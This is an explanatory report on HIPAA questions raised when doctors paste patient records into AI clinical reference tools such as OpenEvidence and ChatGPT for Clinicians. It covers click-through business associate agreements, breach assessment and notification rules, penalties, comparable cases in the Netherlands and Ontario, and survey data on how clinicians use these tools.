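The dispute is about who accepted OpenEvidence's business associate agreement (BAA), not about click-through agreements as such. An electronic contract can satisfy HIPAA if it is valid under state law and has the required contents. If a hospital's chief executive read OpenEvidence's BAA and accepted it for the hospital, the hospital would have a BAA, though the terms might be unfavorable.

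Covered entities are often companies or public bodies with complicated structures. In the University of Kentucky's *HIPAA Business Associate Agreement* (2026), for example, the university enters the agreement on behalf of its health system, UK HealthCare. The agreement also lists as parties several separately incorporated hospitals and other organisations, including a nursing home and a heart institute. No clinician is a party. A doctor in such a system may not know which organisation is the covered entity for a given patient, let alone have the power to sign for it.

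When a staff doctor accepts a vendor's click-through BAA, the hospital loses most of what a BAA is supposed to give it. Some protections for the patient are the same whoever clicks. The vendor promises to protect PHI, HHS can penalise a business associate directly for misusing it, and the servers and encryption don't change. But under Doximity's agreement, for instance, notices to the provider go to the address on the doctor's own member account. If a hospital's staff doctors relied on such an agreement, the hospital might hear about a breach only if one of them read the email and passed it on.

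### A doctor with a private practice

The hospital's argument is strongest when the doctor is an employee. But some doctors own a small practice that bills insurers electronically, and also treat patients at the local hospital without being employed there. Such a practice is a covered entity, and its owner can make contracts for it. If the doctor enters PHI about one of the practice's own patients, the click-through BAA can cover that disclosure, provided it contains what HIPAA requires.

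Doximity's BAA treats the clinician as the covered entity and applies only to PHI about that clinician's patients. If a clinician uses a Doximity tool on behalf of an organisation that has its own BAA with the company, the organisation's BAA applies instead.

The same doctor's hospital patients are a harder case. The hospital may share their PHI with the doctor for treatment, and the doctor then has separate HIPAA duties as a provider. It seems reasonable to rely on the doctor's own BAA for information the doctor holds in that role. The hospital could still object that copying the text out of its EHR violated the doctor's terms of access, but a breach of those terms would not prove that HIPAA forbade the disclosure.

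If the doctor also works two days a week as the hospital's employee, only some entries would fall under a BAA that the doctor had the right to accept, even though the doctor probably uses one OpenEvidence account in the same way all week. Junior partners and employees in a private practice may also lack the right to accept a BAA. If the practice is a company, the company is the covered entity, and someone with authority has to agree for it.

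### A doctor who appears to have authority

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation may have to honour a contract that someone agreed to without its permission, if its own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the person could act for it. For example, a chief medical officer who has signed the hospital's software contracts for years might still have apparent authority even if the board withdrew the power last month without telling any vendors.

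A vendor's belief that a doctor can bind the hospital has to come from something the hospital did, and the doctor's own assurance is not enough. An assurance is about all that an online form can collect. Users of OpenEvidence warrant that they have the "right, authority, and capacity" to agree to its terms. Expected Healthcare's *HIPAA Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, another vendor's online contract, goes further. Whoever accepts it affirms that they can bind their organisation, and the agreement then covers every current and future user from that organisation. If a resident in her first week accepted it, the vendor would have her statement that she could commit the whole hospital, but nothing from the hospital to support it.

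A vendor that doubts a user's authority could ask the hospital. When it has thousands of users at hundreds of hospitals and checks only their National Provider Identifiers, it knows that they are clinicians but not whether they have the authority to sign contracts.

A hospital could also adopt the agreement its doctor accepted after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. It might want to because the BAA would give it rights against the vendor. Ratification can make a contract binding from the date of the original agreement, but it probably would not make the earlier disclosures lawful under HIPAA. The rule allows disclosure only if the covered entity obtains the assurance, and the hospital had not obtained it at the time.

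### A hospital that tolerated the use

Many hospitals have known for some time that their doctors use OpenEvidence. If a hospital knew and did nothing, a doctor might say that it had agreed by its silence.

A hospital that lets doctors use a reference website has not authorized them to send it patients' records or to negotiate contracts for the hospital. The doctor's case is stronger if managers knew that staff were pasting in notes and that OpenEvidence relied on the click-through BAA, but let the practice continue. A court might then find that the hospital had given its doctors authority by its conduct.

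Even so, the hospital would take a risk by making this argument to a regulator. It would have to claim that it obtained "satisfactory assurance" from a contract that none of its managers had read. If the argument failed, the hospital would have admitted that it knew about the disclosures and did not stop them. The hospital's tolerance is a better defense for a doctor facing discipline, because it is unfair to punish one person for something management accepted from everyone.

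ICT&health's account of the Monument case does not establish the main facts. The hospital's argument would succeed fairly easily if the physician was an employee, had entered PHI, and had relied only on the free app's terms. It would be much weaker if the physician had an independent practice and had asked about its patients. The hospital would not need this argument if Monument already had a BAA with OpenEvidence that covered this use, or if no entry contained PHI.

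### What MaineHealth and the University of Houston decided

Anyone who follows MaineHealth's link to OpenEvidence first sees a notice that the health system has no BAA with the company. MaineHealth acknowledges that OpenEvidence advertises itself as HIPAA-compliant when a user agrees to its BAA, but tells staff that "such individual BAAs do not cover the sharing of MaineHealth data with external parties."

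Staff acknowledge the warning by clicking a button below it to proceed to OpenEvidence. In this notice, MaineHealth allows its doctors to use the tool but denies them any authority to agree to its handling of PHI. A doctor there could not easily claim that MaineHealth had tolerated doctors entering PHI.

OpenEvidence would also struggle to claim that a MaineHealth doctor had apparent authority. It had negotiated with MaineHealth over a BAA without reaching terms that MaineHealth found acceptable. Since it knew that the health system had withheld its agreement, it could hardly believe that a doctor had agreed on the system's behalf by opening the app.

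The notice is undated, so it may no longer be current. MaineHealth promised in it to tell staff if the two sides reached an agreement. They may have done so by now, particularly since Pennic reports that the company supports institutional BAAs through its Enterprise version. The notice is also MaineHealth's own legal position, not a ruling by a court or HHS.

The University of Houston addresses the problem in its contract form for vendors, which includes a clause headed "No End User Agreements". Under this clause, any agreement between the vendor and the university or its end users, including a click-through one, does not bind them if it conflicts with the negotiated contract. Suppose a vendor signs this form and later adds a pop-up in which doctors agree that the vendor may sell their patients' PHI. The doctors' agreement would not permit the sale, because the university's contract forbids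 it.

The clause is narrower than MaineHealth's notice. It binds only vendors that have signed the university's contract, so it would not protect a hospital whose doctors had signed up for a free app on their own. It also removes only terms that conflict with the contract. The university's lawyers probably wanted to avoid having to argue about apparent authority at all, though the clause could also mean they worried that click-through terms would bind the university if nobody excluded them.

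### What "HIPAA compliant" covers

OpenEvidence has a reasonable answer to the charge that it misled doctors. A vendor that calls itself HIPAA compliant normally means that it has its own safeguards and is willing to sign a BAA. HHS does not certify software as compliant, and no vendor can promise that every customer will use its product lawfully. A vendor can also have good safeguards without knowing whether a particular user has the authority to agree to its handling of patient records.

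OpenEvidence says on its security page that it encrypts data on its servers and on the way to them, and commissions an outside test of its defences every year. On its *Trust Center* page, it also lists SOC 2 Type 2, a standard report in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The company says there that, at a customer's request, it removes data that is no longer needed. If the customer is the individual doctor, a hospital in Monument's position may need the doctor's help to make the request.

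OpenEvidence also told users about their responsibilities, first in the April 2025 announcement and again in its terms, which refer to the employer's consent. Its click-through BAA also has a legitimate use. A doctor who runs a rural practice alone has no procurement department, and an agreement she can accept in a minute may be the only kind she can get.

The weakness in this defence is that OpenEvidence knows how its users work. It built its business by going directly to doctors, many of whom are hospital employees, and put the conditions that exclude those employees in a document few people read. "HIPAA compliant" describes the service accurately, but it doesn't tell an employed doctor whether the hospital has agreed, which is what the doctor needs to know. Paragi gives clinicians and trainees in Louisiana a simpler rule, which is never to enter PHI unless their institution has an active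 BAA. Levy Library knew about the April 2025 announcement and still advises its readers to keep PHI out of their questions.

### ChatGPT for Clinicians

OpenEvidence is not the only company that offers BAAs to individual doctors. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for searching medical evidence, writing letters to insurers and summarising patient records. Aguilar (2026) reported in *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* that it was open only to clinicians with a National Provider Identifier and competed directly with the free tools from OpenEvidence and Doximity.

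In its *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page, OpenAI tells clinicians that they can review and sign a BAA in their account settings and must not enter PHI until they do. Signing up for the service is therefore separate from accepting the BAA, and a doctor has to find the contract. Under OpenEvidence's May 2025 terms, by contrast, the BAA came with ordinary use of the app.

OpenAI also says directly that clinicians who share PHI must both have a BAA and be "authorized to sign" one for their account. This is clearer than a reference to an employer's consent in the middle of long terms of use, but the mention of the account could mislead. A hospital doctor who created the account herself may well think she is authorised to sign for it, when she needs authority to sign for the hospital whose patients she is asking about.

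OpenAI directs organisations that want a BAA covering several users to a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. According to its help page on its other agreements, it does not offer a BAA for ChatGPT Business. A clinician can sign up for the individual version even if their organisation already uses ChatGPT for Healthcare, and could then have two accounts under different agreements.

Aguilar quoted OpenAI's description of the free product as being for "individual clinicians whose hospitals or clinics don't yet offer a centralized AI tool". Some of those clinicians own their clinics and can sign a BAA. The rest work for organisations that have not yet chosen a tool, and they are the doctors least likely to have permission to sign one. If a hospital blocked OpenEvidence and its staff doctors moved to ChatGPT for Clinicians, someone with authority would still need to agree on the hospital's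 behalf before the doctors entered any PHI.

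## When entering records counts as a reportable breach

If a hospital's doctor sends PHI to an AI vendor without a valid BAA, HIPAA normally presumes a breach, which the hospital must report to the patients and HHS. The hospital does not have to report it if an exception applies or it can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. No source found so far reports that Monument Health, HHS or a court has determined that the Monument case was a breach.

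### How HIPAA defines a breach

eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI in a way that the privacy rules do not permit and that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information. A hospital's privacy officer, who oversees its compliance with those rules, would have to answer four questions:

1. Did the entries contain PHI?
2. Did the privacy rules forbid the disclosure?
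3. Does the disclosure fall outside all three exceptions in the definition?
4. Is the hospital unable to show, after assessing at least four factors, a low probability that the information has been compromised?

If every answer is yes, the hospital has a breach.

Before September 2013, an improper disclosure was a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient, according to JD Supra's *How to Analyze a HIPAA Breach*. Under that easier test, a hospital could have argued that a software company had no reason to embarrass or defraud anyone. HHS replaced the harm test with the presumption to make the assessment more objective. But the current definition does not explain what "compromised" means, so privacy officers can still disagree about borderline cases.

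The hospital has the burden of proof, as HHS explains in its guidance on the *Breach Notification Rule*. It should keep either evidence that it sent every required notice or a written record of why it did not have to send one.

The duty to notify applies only to "unsecured" PHI, meaning PHI that unauthorised people could read. HHS accepts encryption and destruction as ways to secure it. OpenEvidence encrypts the data on its servers, but this does not settle whether a pasted note is secured, because the company has to decrypt the note to answer a question about it and can therefore read it.

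### The three exceptions

The exceptions cover small mistakes, mostly inside one organisation, and they rarely fit a doctor who pastes notes into an outside website.

One exception covers a workforce member who unintentionally acquires, opens or uses PHI in good faith and within the scope of their authority. A nurse who opens the wrong chart and closes it has not caused a breach. The doctor who pastes notes may also have acted in good faith, but the exception does not cover disclosures such as sending a note to a software company.

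Another exception covers inadvertent disclosures between two people authorised to see PHI at the same organisation, such as when a doctor emails a laboratory report to the wrong colleague. It also applies between providers who have formally joined in an organised health care arrangement, such as a hospital and its independent doctors. An AI vendor's staff would not normally belong to either group.

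The last exception applies if the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information. An example is a nurse who hands discharge papers to the wrong patient and takes them back before he has read them. A disclosure to an AI vendor might qualify if the vendor's system discarded every entry as soon as it had answered and kept no logs. A vendor that stored the notes for months was plainly able to retain them, even if it deleted them later. The deletion can still help the hospital, but only in the four-factor assessment.

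### The four factors

The regulation lists four factors without assigning them weights, and a hospital may consider others:

- The nature and extent of the PHI, including the types of identifier and the likelihood that someone could re-identify the patients. A name next to a psychiatric diagnosis is worse than an admission date next to a broken wrist.
- The unauthorised person who used or received the PHI. In its 2013 commentary on the rule, HHS treated a recipient with its own legal duty to protect the information, such as another hospital, as less of a risk than a stranger.
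- Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the PHI. If a hospital recovers a stolen laptop and a technical examination shows that nobody opened the files, this factor favours the hospital.
- The extent to which the hospital has reduced the risk, for instance by getting the recipient to destroy the information and promise not to use it.

A doctor's good motives are not on the list. They may affect how the hospital treats the doctor, but they do not make the vendor less likely to keep or misuse the notes.

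### An assessment of 120 pasted notes

In a hypothetical case, a doctor employed by a hospital has pasted the admission notes of 120 patients into a free AI tool over five months. Every note contains the patient's name, date of birth and record number, and ten of them mention HIV or a psychiatric illness. The hospital has no business associate agreement (BAA) with the vendor, the doctor had no authority to accept one, and none of the exceptions applies. The privacy officer asks the vendor what has happened to the notes.

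In one version of the case, the vendor deletes all 120 notes within a week. It confirms in writing that the deletion included backups, that no employee had opened the notes, and that it had not trained a model on them or passed them to anyone. In the other version, the vendor replies that it keeps users' entries indefinitely and that its terms allow it to reuse them after removing identifiers. It does not say whether any employee has read the notes.

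| Factor | Vendor deletes the notes and confirms it | Vendor keeps the notes and may reuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the PHI | Full notes with names, some very sensitive; points towards a breach | The same |
| Recipient | A company that has promised to protect PHI; helps the hospital somewhat | A company that also claims a right to reuse the data; helps less |
| Acquired or viewed | The servers received the notes, but no employee opened them | The servers received the notes, and employees may have read them |
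| Reduction of the risk | Prompt deletion, confirmed in writing; helps considerably | None |
| Conclusion | Arguable | A breach |

If the vendor keeps the notes, the hospital has almost no evidence to overcome the presumption of a breach. It would have to show that a company holding 120 named patients' notes for as long as it likes is unlikely to compromise them. The vendor has the evidence for that and has declined to provide it, so the hospital should notify the patients.

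If the vendor deletes the notes, a privacy officer could reasonably decide that no breach occurred, because the notes were on one company's servers for at most five months, nobody read them, and they would no longer exist. The written confirmation matters because it covers each way the information could have spread. An email saying only "your data has been removed" would not rule out that copies remained in backups or that the company had already trained a model on the text.

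### Where privacy officers could differ

Another privacy officer could still send the letters despite the same deletion. The hospital cannot inspect the vendor's servers, and the vendor has an interest in reassuring the hospital. In its 2013 commentary, HHS allows a hospital to rely on a business associate's assurance that it destroyed information, but warns that an assurance from some other third parties may not be enough. Having concluded that it had no valid BAA with the vendor, the hospital would have to decide which kind of recipient the vendor is.

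The vendor's promise to the doctor may still oblige it to protect the notes, even though the promise did not give the hospital permission to disclose them. A hospital can reject the click-through agreement as authorisation and still cite it as a reason to think the information is safer with the vendor than with a stranger. A cautious officer would give that argument some weight, though probably not enough to decide the case.

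The officers might also disagree about whether software can "acquire" a note that no human reads. One could say that the vendor acquired the note when it reached the vendor's servers, while another could say that a patient's privacy suffers only when a person learns something. The regulation's wording, "acquired or viewed", supports the first view, since the word "acquired" would be unnecessary if only viewing mattered.

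What the doctor entered may matter more than how the vendor handled it. Suppose the 120 entries were short descriptions, each with an age, a sex, some symptoms and an admission date. The dates make them PHI under Safe Harbor, but an employee of the vendor would struggle to identify most of the patients. A hospital could argue for a low probability of compromise even if the vendor kept everything, but it would first have to check that none of the descriptions fit only one person.

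HHS allows a hospital to skip the assessment and notify everyone. For 120 patients, postage would cost very little, while the assessment might take a lawyer several days. But the letters will worry patients about notes that may have been deleted months ago, and some patients may become less frank with their doctors. Not sending them is riskier for the hospital, which would have to defend its reasoning if HHS investigated. When the records include full notes and names, most hospitals would probably be wise to notify, although not notifying would be defensible if the hospital had detailed confirmation that the records were deleted.

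A successful assessment removes only the duty to notify. The doctor's disclosure would still have violated the privacy rules, and HHS could still penalise the hospital for it.

### Telling the patients

After discovering a breach, a hospital must write to each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at the latest. It must send the letter by first-class post, or by email if the patient has agreed to that. As far as possible, the letter must describe:

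- what happened and which types of information were involved
- how patients can protect themselves from harm
- what the hospital is doing to investigate, limit the damage and prevent another breach
- how to contact the hospital

Under 45 CFR 164.404, the hospital's duty to notify extends to patients whose protected health information it reasonably believes the breach exposed. If the vendor's logs were incomplete and the hospital could narrow the list only to 150 patients, it might have to write to all 150.

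The 60 days are an outer limit. HHS expects a hospital to notify patients as soon as it reasonably can, after a reasonable time to investigate, according to the agency's commentary in *HIPAA Regulations*, a reprint of the rules by the law firm Bricker Graydon. A hospital that finished its investigation on day 20 could not simply wait until day 60.

The notification period can also start before the privacy officer learns of the breach. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a hospital discovers a breach on the first day that any member of its workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a nurse watched the doctor paste a named patient's note in March and understood what she was seeing, the hospital may have discovered that breach in March, even if its privacy office learned of it in October.

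Even a small breach can become public if the hospital has outdated contact details. If it lacks current details for ten or more of the patients, it must post a notice on its homepage for at least 90 days or use major print or broadcast media, and provide a toll-free number. In the invented case, ten wrong addresses among the 120 would trigger this requirement.

If the leak happens at the vendor instead, for example because a hacker breaks into its servers, a vendor that is a business associate must notify the hospital. eCFR's *§ 164.410 Notification by a business associate* similarly counts the vendor's deadline from when it knew or should have known of the breach. The hospital remains responsible for making sure the patients are told.

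### Reporting to HHS and the 500-patient threshold

The hospital must report every breach of unsecured PHI to HHS, but the deadline depends on how many people the breach affects. If it affects 500 or more, eCFR's *§ 164.408 Notification to the Secretary* requires the hospital to report it at the same time as it notifies the patients. If it affects fewer than 500, the hospital must log the breach and report it within 60 days after the end of the calendar year in which it discovered the breach, even if the doctor entered the notes in an earlier year.

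HHS publishes a list of the larger breaches. The 2009 statute required it to list breaches involving more than 500 people, as Federal Register's *Breach notification for unsecured protected health information* (2009) records, and HHS's own list includes those with exactly 500. Hospitals must also tell prominent media outlets about a breach that affects more than 500 residents of one state. A hospital system that operates in two states could therefore have a breach large enough for the public list but not for the media notice:

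| Patients affected | Letters to patients | Report to HHS | HHS's public list | Notice to media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 60 days of the year's end | No | No |
| 600 (450 in South Dakota, 150 in Wyoming) | Within 60 days of discovery | With the letters | Yes | No |
| 600, all in South Dakota | Within 60 days of discovery | With the letters | Yes | Yes |

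A breach affecting just over 100 patients would not appear on the list, so Monument Health could have found such a breach without being listed. HHS does not publish a hospital-by-hospital list of breaches affecting fewer than 500 patients. It gives Congress annual totals for them, which run to tens of thousands of reports.

The Monument case could still meet the threshold, because ICT&health's "more than 100" is only a minimum. A journalist who knew of 600 records would probably have written "more than 500" or "hundreds", so a figure not far above 100 is more likely, but the hospital might have found more entries after it gave out the number. The number of records may also exceed the number of patients, since a hundred records could belong to 70 people if some had been admitted more than once.

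Other doctors' entries could also raise the total. The 500-person threshold applies to each breach, and the regulation does not specify whether five doctors who each pasted 120 patients' notes into the same tool caused one breach affecting 600 patients or five affecting 120 each. A hospital would have a reason to prefer five, because each would fall below the threshold. If the doctors had all followed the same bad instruction from a manager, however, its lawyers might think the argument for one breach was stronger.

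It is also too early to conclude much from the absence of a patient notice or a report to HHS. If Monument discovered a breach on 6 November 2026, the day ICT&health published its article, it would have until 5 January 2027 to notify patients. Monument must have known of the physician's entries by then and probably learned of them earlier, which would mean an earlier deadline. If the breach affected fewer than 500 people, the report to HHS would not be due until 1 March 2027.

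### South Dakota and Wyoming law

Both states where Monument operates have their own breach laws. South Dakota's law, as it took effect in 2018, covers a person's name combined with health information. It gives an organisation 60 days to notify residents and requires a report to the state's attorney general if the breach affects more than 250 of them. Wyoming's law has covered names combined with medical information since 2015, but it applies only if the incident causes loss or injury to a resident, or the organisation reasonably believes that it will.

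These laws usually add little for a hospital. Each treats an organisation that HIPAA regulates as compliant if it notifies the state's residents as HIPAA requires. It is less clear what the laws require if the hospital decides under HIPAA that it need not notify anyone. South Dakota has its own exemption for breaches that are unlikely to harm people, but an organisation must notify the attorney general before using it. A hospital that had decided against sending 120 letters might therefore still want to ask a South Dakota lawyer whether it should contact the attorney general.

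### Penalties for the hospital and discipline for the doctor

HIPAA's civil penalties depend mainly on how blameworthy the hospital was. HHS adjusts the amounts for inflation. These are the figures it set in August 2024, and any later adjustment would make them slightly higher:

| The hospital's fault | Penalty for each violation |
|---|---|
| It did not know and could not reasonably have known | $141 to $71,162 |
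| It had reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,424 to $71,162 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,232 to $71,162 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $71,162 to $2,134,831 |

Wilful neglect means the hospital consciously ignored its duty or was recklessly indifferent to it. A hospital that did not know its doctors were pasting notes would be near the top of the table, while one whose managers knew and let it continue could be near the bottom. The August 2024 rules also capped penalties for identical violations in one calendar year at $2,134,831, and since 2019 HHS has applied lower caps to the three less serious categories. HHS normally cannot impose a civil penalty if the hospital was not guilty of wilful neglect and corrected the problem within 30 days.

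Reporting a breach late can cost more than the mistake that caused it. According to the National Law Review, a miscommunication among staff led Presence Health, an Illinois hospital system, to notify HHS of a breach 101 days after discovering it, patients after 104 days and the media after 105. Presence Health later paid HHS $475,000 to settle the case. Each day past the deadline is a separate violation. Presence Health's letters to patients were 44 days late, which would bring a penalty of $6,204 at the lowest daily rate in the table. At the lowest rate for uncorrected wilful neglect, the penalty would exceed $3 million before the annual cap is applied.

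HIPAA also requires hospitals to have written breach procedures, train their employees on them, and apply "appropriate sanctions" to workforce members who do not comply. HHS does not specify what is appropriate. A doctor who pasted one note before the hospital had issued any guidance might need only a conversation and some training. One who clicked through a warning like MaineHealth's 120 times could reasonably expect a formal reprimand or worse. The sanctions rule covers the hospital's workforce, so the hospital would more likely discipline an independent doctor under its medical staff rules, which allow it to restrict the doctor's right to treat patients there.

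### Cases in the Netherlands and Ontario

Regulators outside the United States have handled cases in which staff let patient information reach unapproved AI tools. They applied different laws, so their decisions do not settle what HHS would do.

In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in *Caution* (2024) that it had received several reports of data breaches caused by employees entering personal data into AI chatbots. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) reports that in one case a family doctor's assistant put patients' private information into a program based on ChatGPT, whose developer stored it on its servers and could have used it for training. The assistant had acted against the employer's instructions, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. A telecoms company also reported that an employee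 had entered a file of customers' addresses.

The Dutch authority was concerned that the chatbot's developer could gain unauthorised access to the data. Its spokeswoman told the broadcaster NOS that once the information is in the system, "you no longer have control of it". That is close to the stricter view of the 120 notes, in which the vendor's possession of the text is enough. The authority responded by publicly warning employers that they must make clear agreements with staff if they permit chatbots. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* adds that organisations can face fines if they fail to report such breaches. European law generally gives them 72 hours to tell the regulator and has no separate annual timetable for small breaches.

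The Ontario case involved a transcription tool and only seven patients. On 23 September 2024, the AI tool Otter.ai joined a hospital's online meeting about liver patients, recorded it and emailed a summary to the participants. The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 but still had the meeting in his personal calendar. Nobody had meant to give the tool patient information, but the hospital reported a privacy breach because the transcript included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

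The hospital asked all 65 people on the email list to delete the message, and 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. It also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The Commissioner's office criticised the hospital for not asking the company itself, since the hospital was responsible for the information. An American hospital that relied on its doctor to request deletion from OpenEvidence could have the same problem, and without the vendor's confirmation it would lose its best argument that there was a low probability the records had been compromised.

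The Ontario hospital wrote to five of the patients on 17 December 2024. Two had died, so it sent one letter to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's electronic record. The letters went out 85 days after the meeting. Under HIPAA, they would have been 25 days late if the hospital had discovered the breach on the day the summary arrived.

The Commissioner's office closed its review in October 2025 without a fine. It recommended that the hospital request deletion directly, change its breach procedure so that the privacy office makes such requests immediately, and check that departing doctors lose access to meetings. By then the hospital had blocked such tools on its network and rewritten its training. The physician had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but neither course covered AI tools.

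## How much doctors use these tools and what a block costs them

When a hospital blocks OpenEvidence, its doctors can't paste patient records into the tool, but they also can't ask it questions that contain no protected health information (PHI). How much doctors lose depends on how heavily they rely on the tool and how good the alternatives are. Researchers have documented the use of OpenEvidence in detail but disagree about the quality of its answers.

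### Unapproved use and misuse

Unapproved use, or working with a tool the hospital has not reviewed or authorised, is not the same as misuse. Misuse means doing something with a tool that the law or the hospital's rules forbid, such as entering PHI without a valid BAA. A doctor can do either without the other:

| | Doctor enters no PHI | Doctor enters PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital has not reviewed the tool | Unapproved use, but HIPAA does not restrict the question | Unapproved use, and also misuse if no valid BAA covers it |
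| Hospital has approved the tool | Ordinary use | Permitted if the institutional agreement covers it, otherwise misuse |

A hospital may object to a doctor using an unreviewed app even if the doctor enters no PHI, because nobody there has checked whether the app's answers are reliable. That concern is about quality of care, and a privacy officer would have nothing to report.

Unapproved use was common at Mount Sinai. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor and the system's chief clinical innovation officer, told Lohr about an overnight shift in the summer of 2025 when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, the two medical students and the resident working with him were consulting OpenEvidence. About 3,000 of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors were regular users, and the vendor knew about them before Mount Sinai's leaders did. The figure doesn't show how many of them had ever entered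 PHI. Mount Sinai has since linked the tool to its EHR.

Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) likewise describes doctors as often bypassing their IT departments to use AI in patient care.

### Why doctors adopt the tools

Doctors have more to read than they used to. Joel Gordon, a family physician and the chief medical information officer of UW Health, told a panel in May 2026 that "every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick'", according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. Emergency doctors have only minutes to read such a chart for a patient they have never met. The number of drugs and treatments is also growing, as is the share of patients with several chronic illnesses.

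The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that doctors most often use AI to summarise research and standards of care. Offcall, a career information service, surveyed 1,000 physicians in 2025 and found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT.

Doctors without specialists nearby have a further reason to use these tools. Barbara Creighton treats complex cases at a community hospital in Fairbanks, Alaska, including patients with several failing organs. A large medical centre might call in an infectious disease expert, a lung specialist and a gastroenterologist. Creighton's hospital pays a bigger centre for specialist consultations, but she told Lohr that she increasingly asks OpenEvidence instead, which saves her time and the hospital money. Her experience may be relevant to Monument Health, which also serves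 a thinly populated region, although Monument may have more specialists.

The most recent survey, from Doximity, which sells a competing AI tool, came out six days after ICT&health's article about Monument. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 12 November that the survey found more than half of US physicians use AI daily. They increasingly use it for clinical work such as searching the literature, although they worry about its accuracy and its effect on trainees. According to Doximity's own headline, few physicians have clear rules for using AI.

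The daily figure is uncertain. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 Doximity report that put daily use at 74%. Daily use is unlikely to have fallen that far in eight months, so the two surveys probably asked different questions or reached different doctors.

### The pressure to add patient details

Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are both common antibiotics for bladder infections. But nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. A doctor who mentions the patient's failing kidneys and warfarin use should get a more useful answer than one who asks about bladder infections in general.

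Neither detail identifies the patient. But a complicated patient may have a dozen relevant facts spread over several pages of the chart, and copying the whole note is quicker than picking them out. The doctors who need the most help, such as those working outside their specialty, have the strongest reason to enter too much because they find it harder to tell which facts are relevant. A surgeon who doesn't know that warfarin matters has no reason to type it, and might sensibly paste everything and let the software find what is important.

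This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) would have been the best available test because it sampled equal numbers of OpenEvidence questions with and without patient information, but it did not report answer quality separately for each half.

They did release all the questions, lightly rewritten to remove identifying details, and printed a random sample of 20 in the paper. One of the 20 is about which antifungal cream to use on an infected skin fold that contains a chronic draining wound. Another is about how to manage a pregnancy when the baby scores 4 out of 10 on a test of its health but the amniotic fluid is adequate. A real patient probably prompted each question, but a specialist could answer either without knowing who the patient was.

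### The JAMA study of 271 million questions

On 15 October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use a tool like OpenEvidence. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed the questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians. The others were mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who asked more questions per month than the physicians did. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions by purpose and topic.

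Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the research as federally funded and led from Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. In *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?*, the Swiss physician Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026) points out that three of the authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the company. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the authors' interpretation of the data, but the counts could only have come from OpenEvidence's records.

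Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period, and 90% of users returned from one month to the next. The US has roughly a million practising physicians, so the 556,200 who had used the tool at some point make up a little over half of them. That is broadly consistent with the claim that more than half are regular users, though the count would also include a doctor who tried it once in 2024.

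About 52% of questions concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% and diagnosis for 13.9%. Jeannot observes that most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis or exam questions, so researchers have done the least work on the treatment and management questions that doctors ask most often.

Doctors also often asked about fields other than their own. The share of questions outside the doctor's specialty ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. This complicates OpenEvidence's argument that doctors can judge how far to trust the tool because they are experts, which its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, made in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The company says doctors start with questions they can already answer and then branch out. But a heart specialist who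 has checked 20 answers about heart failure has learned little about the quality of the answers on skin disease, and will find a mistake there much harder to spot.

Younger doctors used the tool most. Physicians within ten years of graduation were 2.54 times as common among its users as in the workforce, and residents and fellows, who are still in training, were 1.84 times as common. In an accompanying editorial, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross asked whether the tool's summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that develops clinical judgement. They also warned that a paper the tool cites may not apply to the patient.

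The researchers measured use, so they could not tell whether the answers were right, whether doctors followed them, or whether any patient benefited. A doctor who returns every month evidently finds the tool worthwhile, but that might be because it is fast rather than accurate.

### How often questions contain patient details

Jeannot's summary of the *JAMA* study doesn't include a figure for how many questions described a patient, let alone identified one. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports an earlier impression from Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, who was then working through 90 million queries. He said about 60% of searches were about clinical decisions, with a physician describing a patient's profile and other conditions and asking what to do. The 60% is the share of searches about decisions, so it shouldn't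 be read as the share that included patient details, much less PHI.

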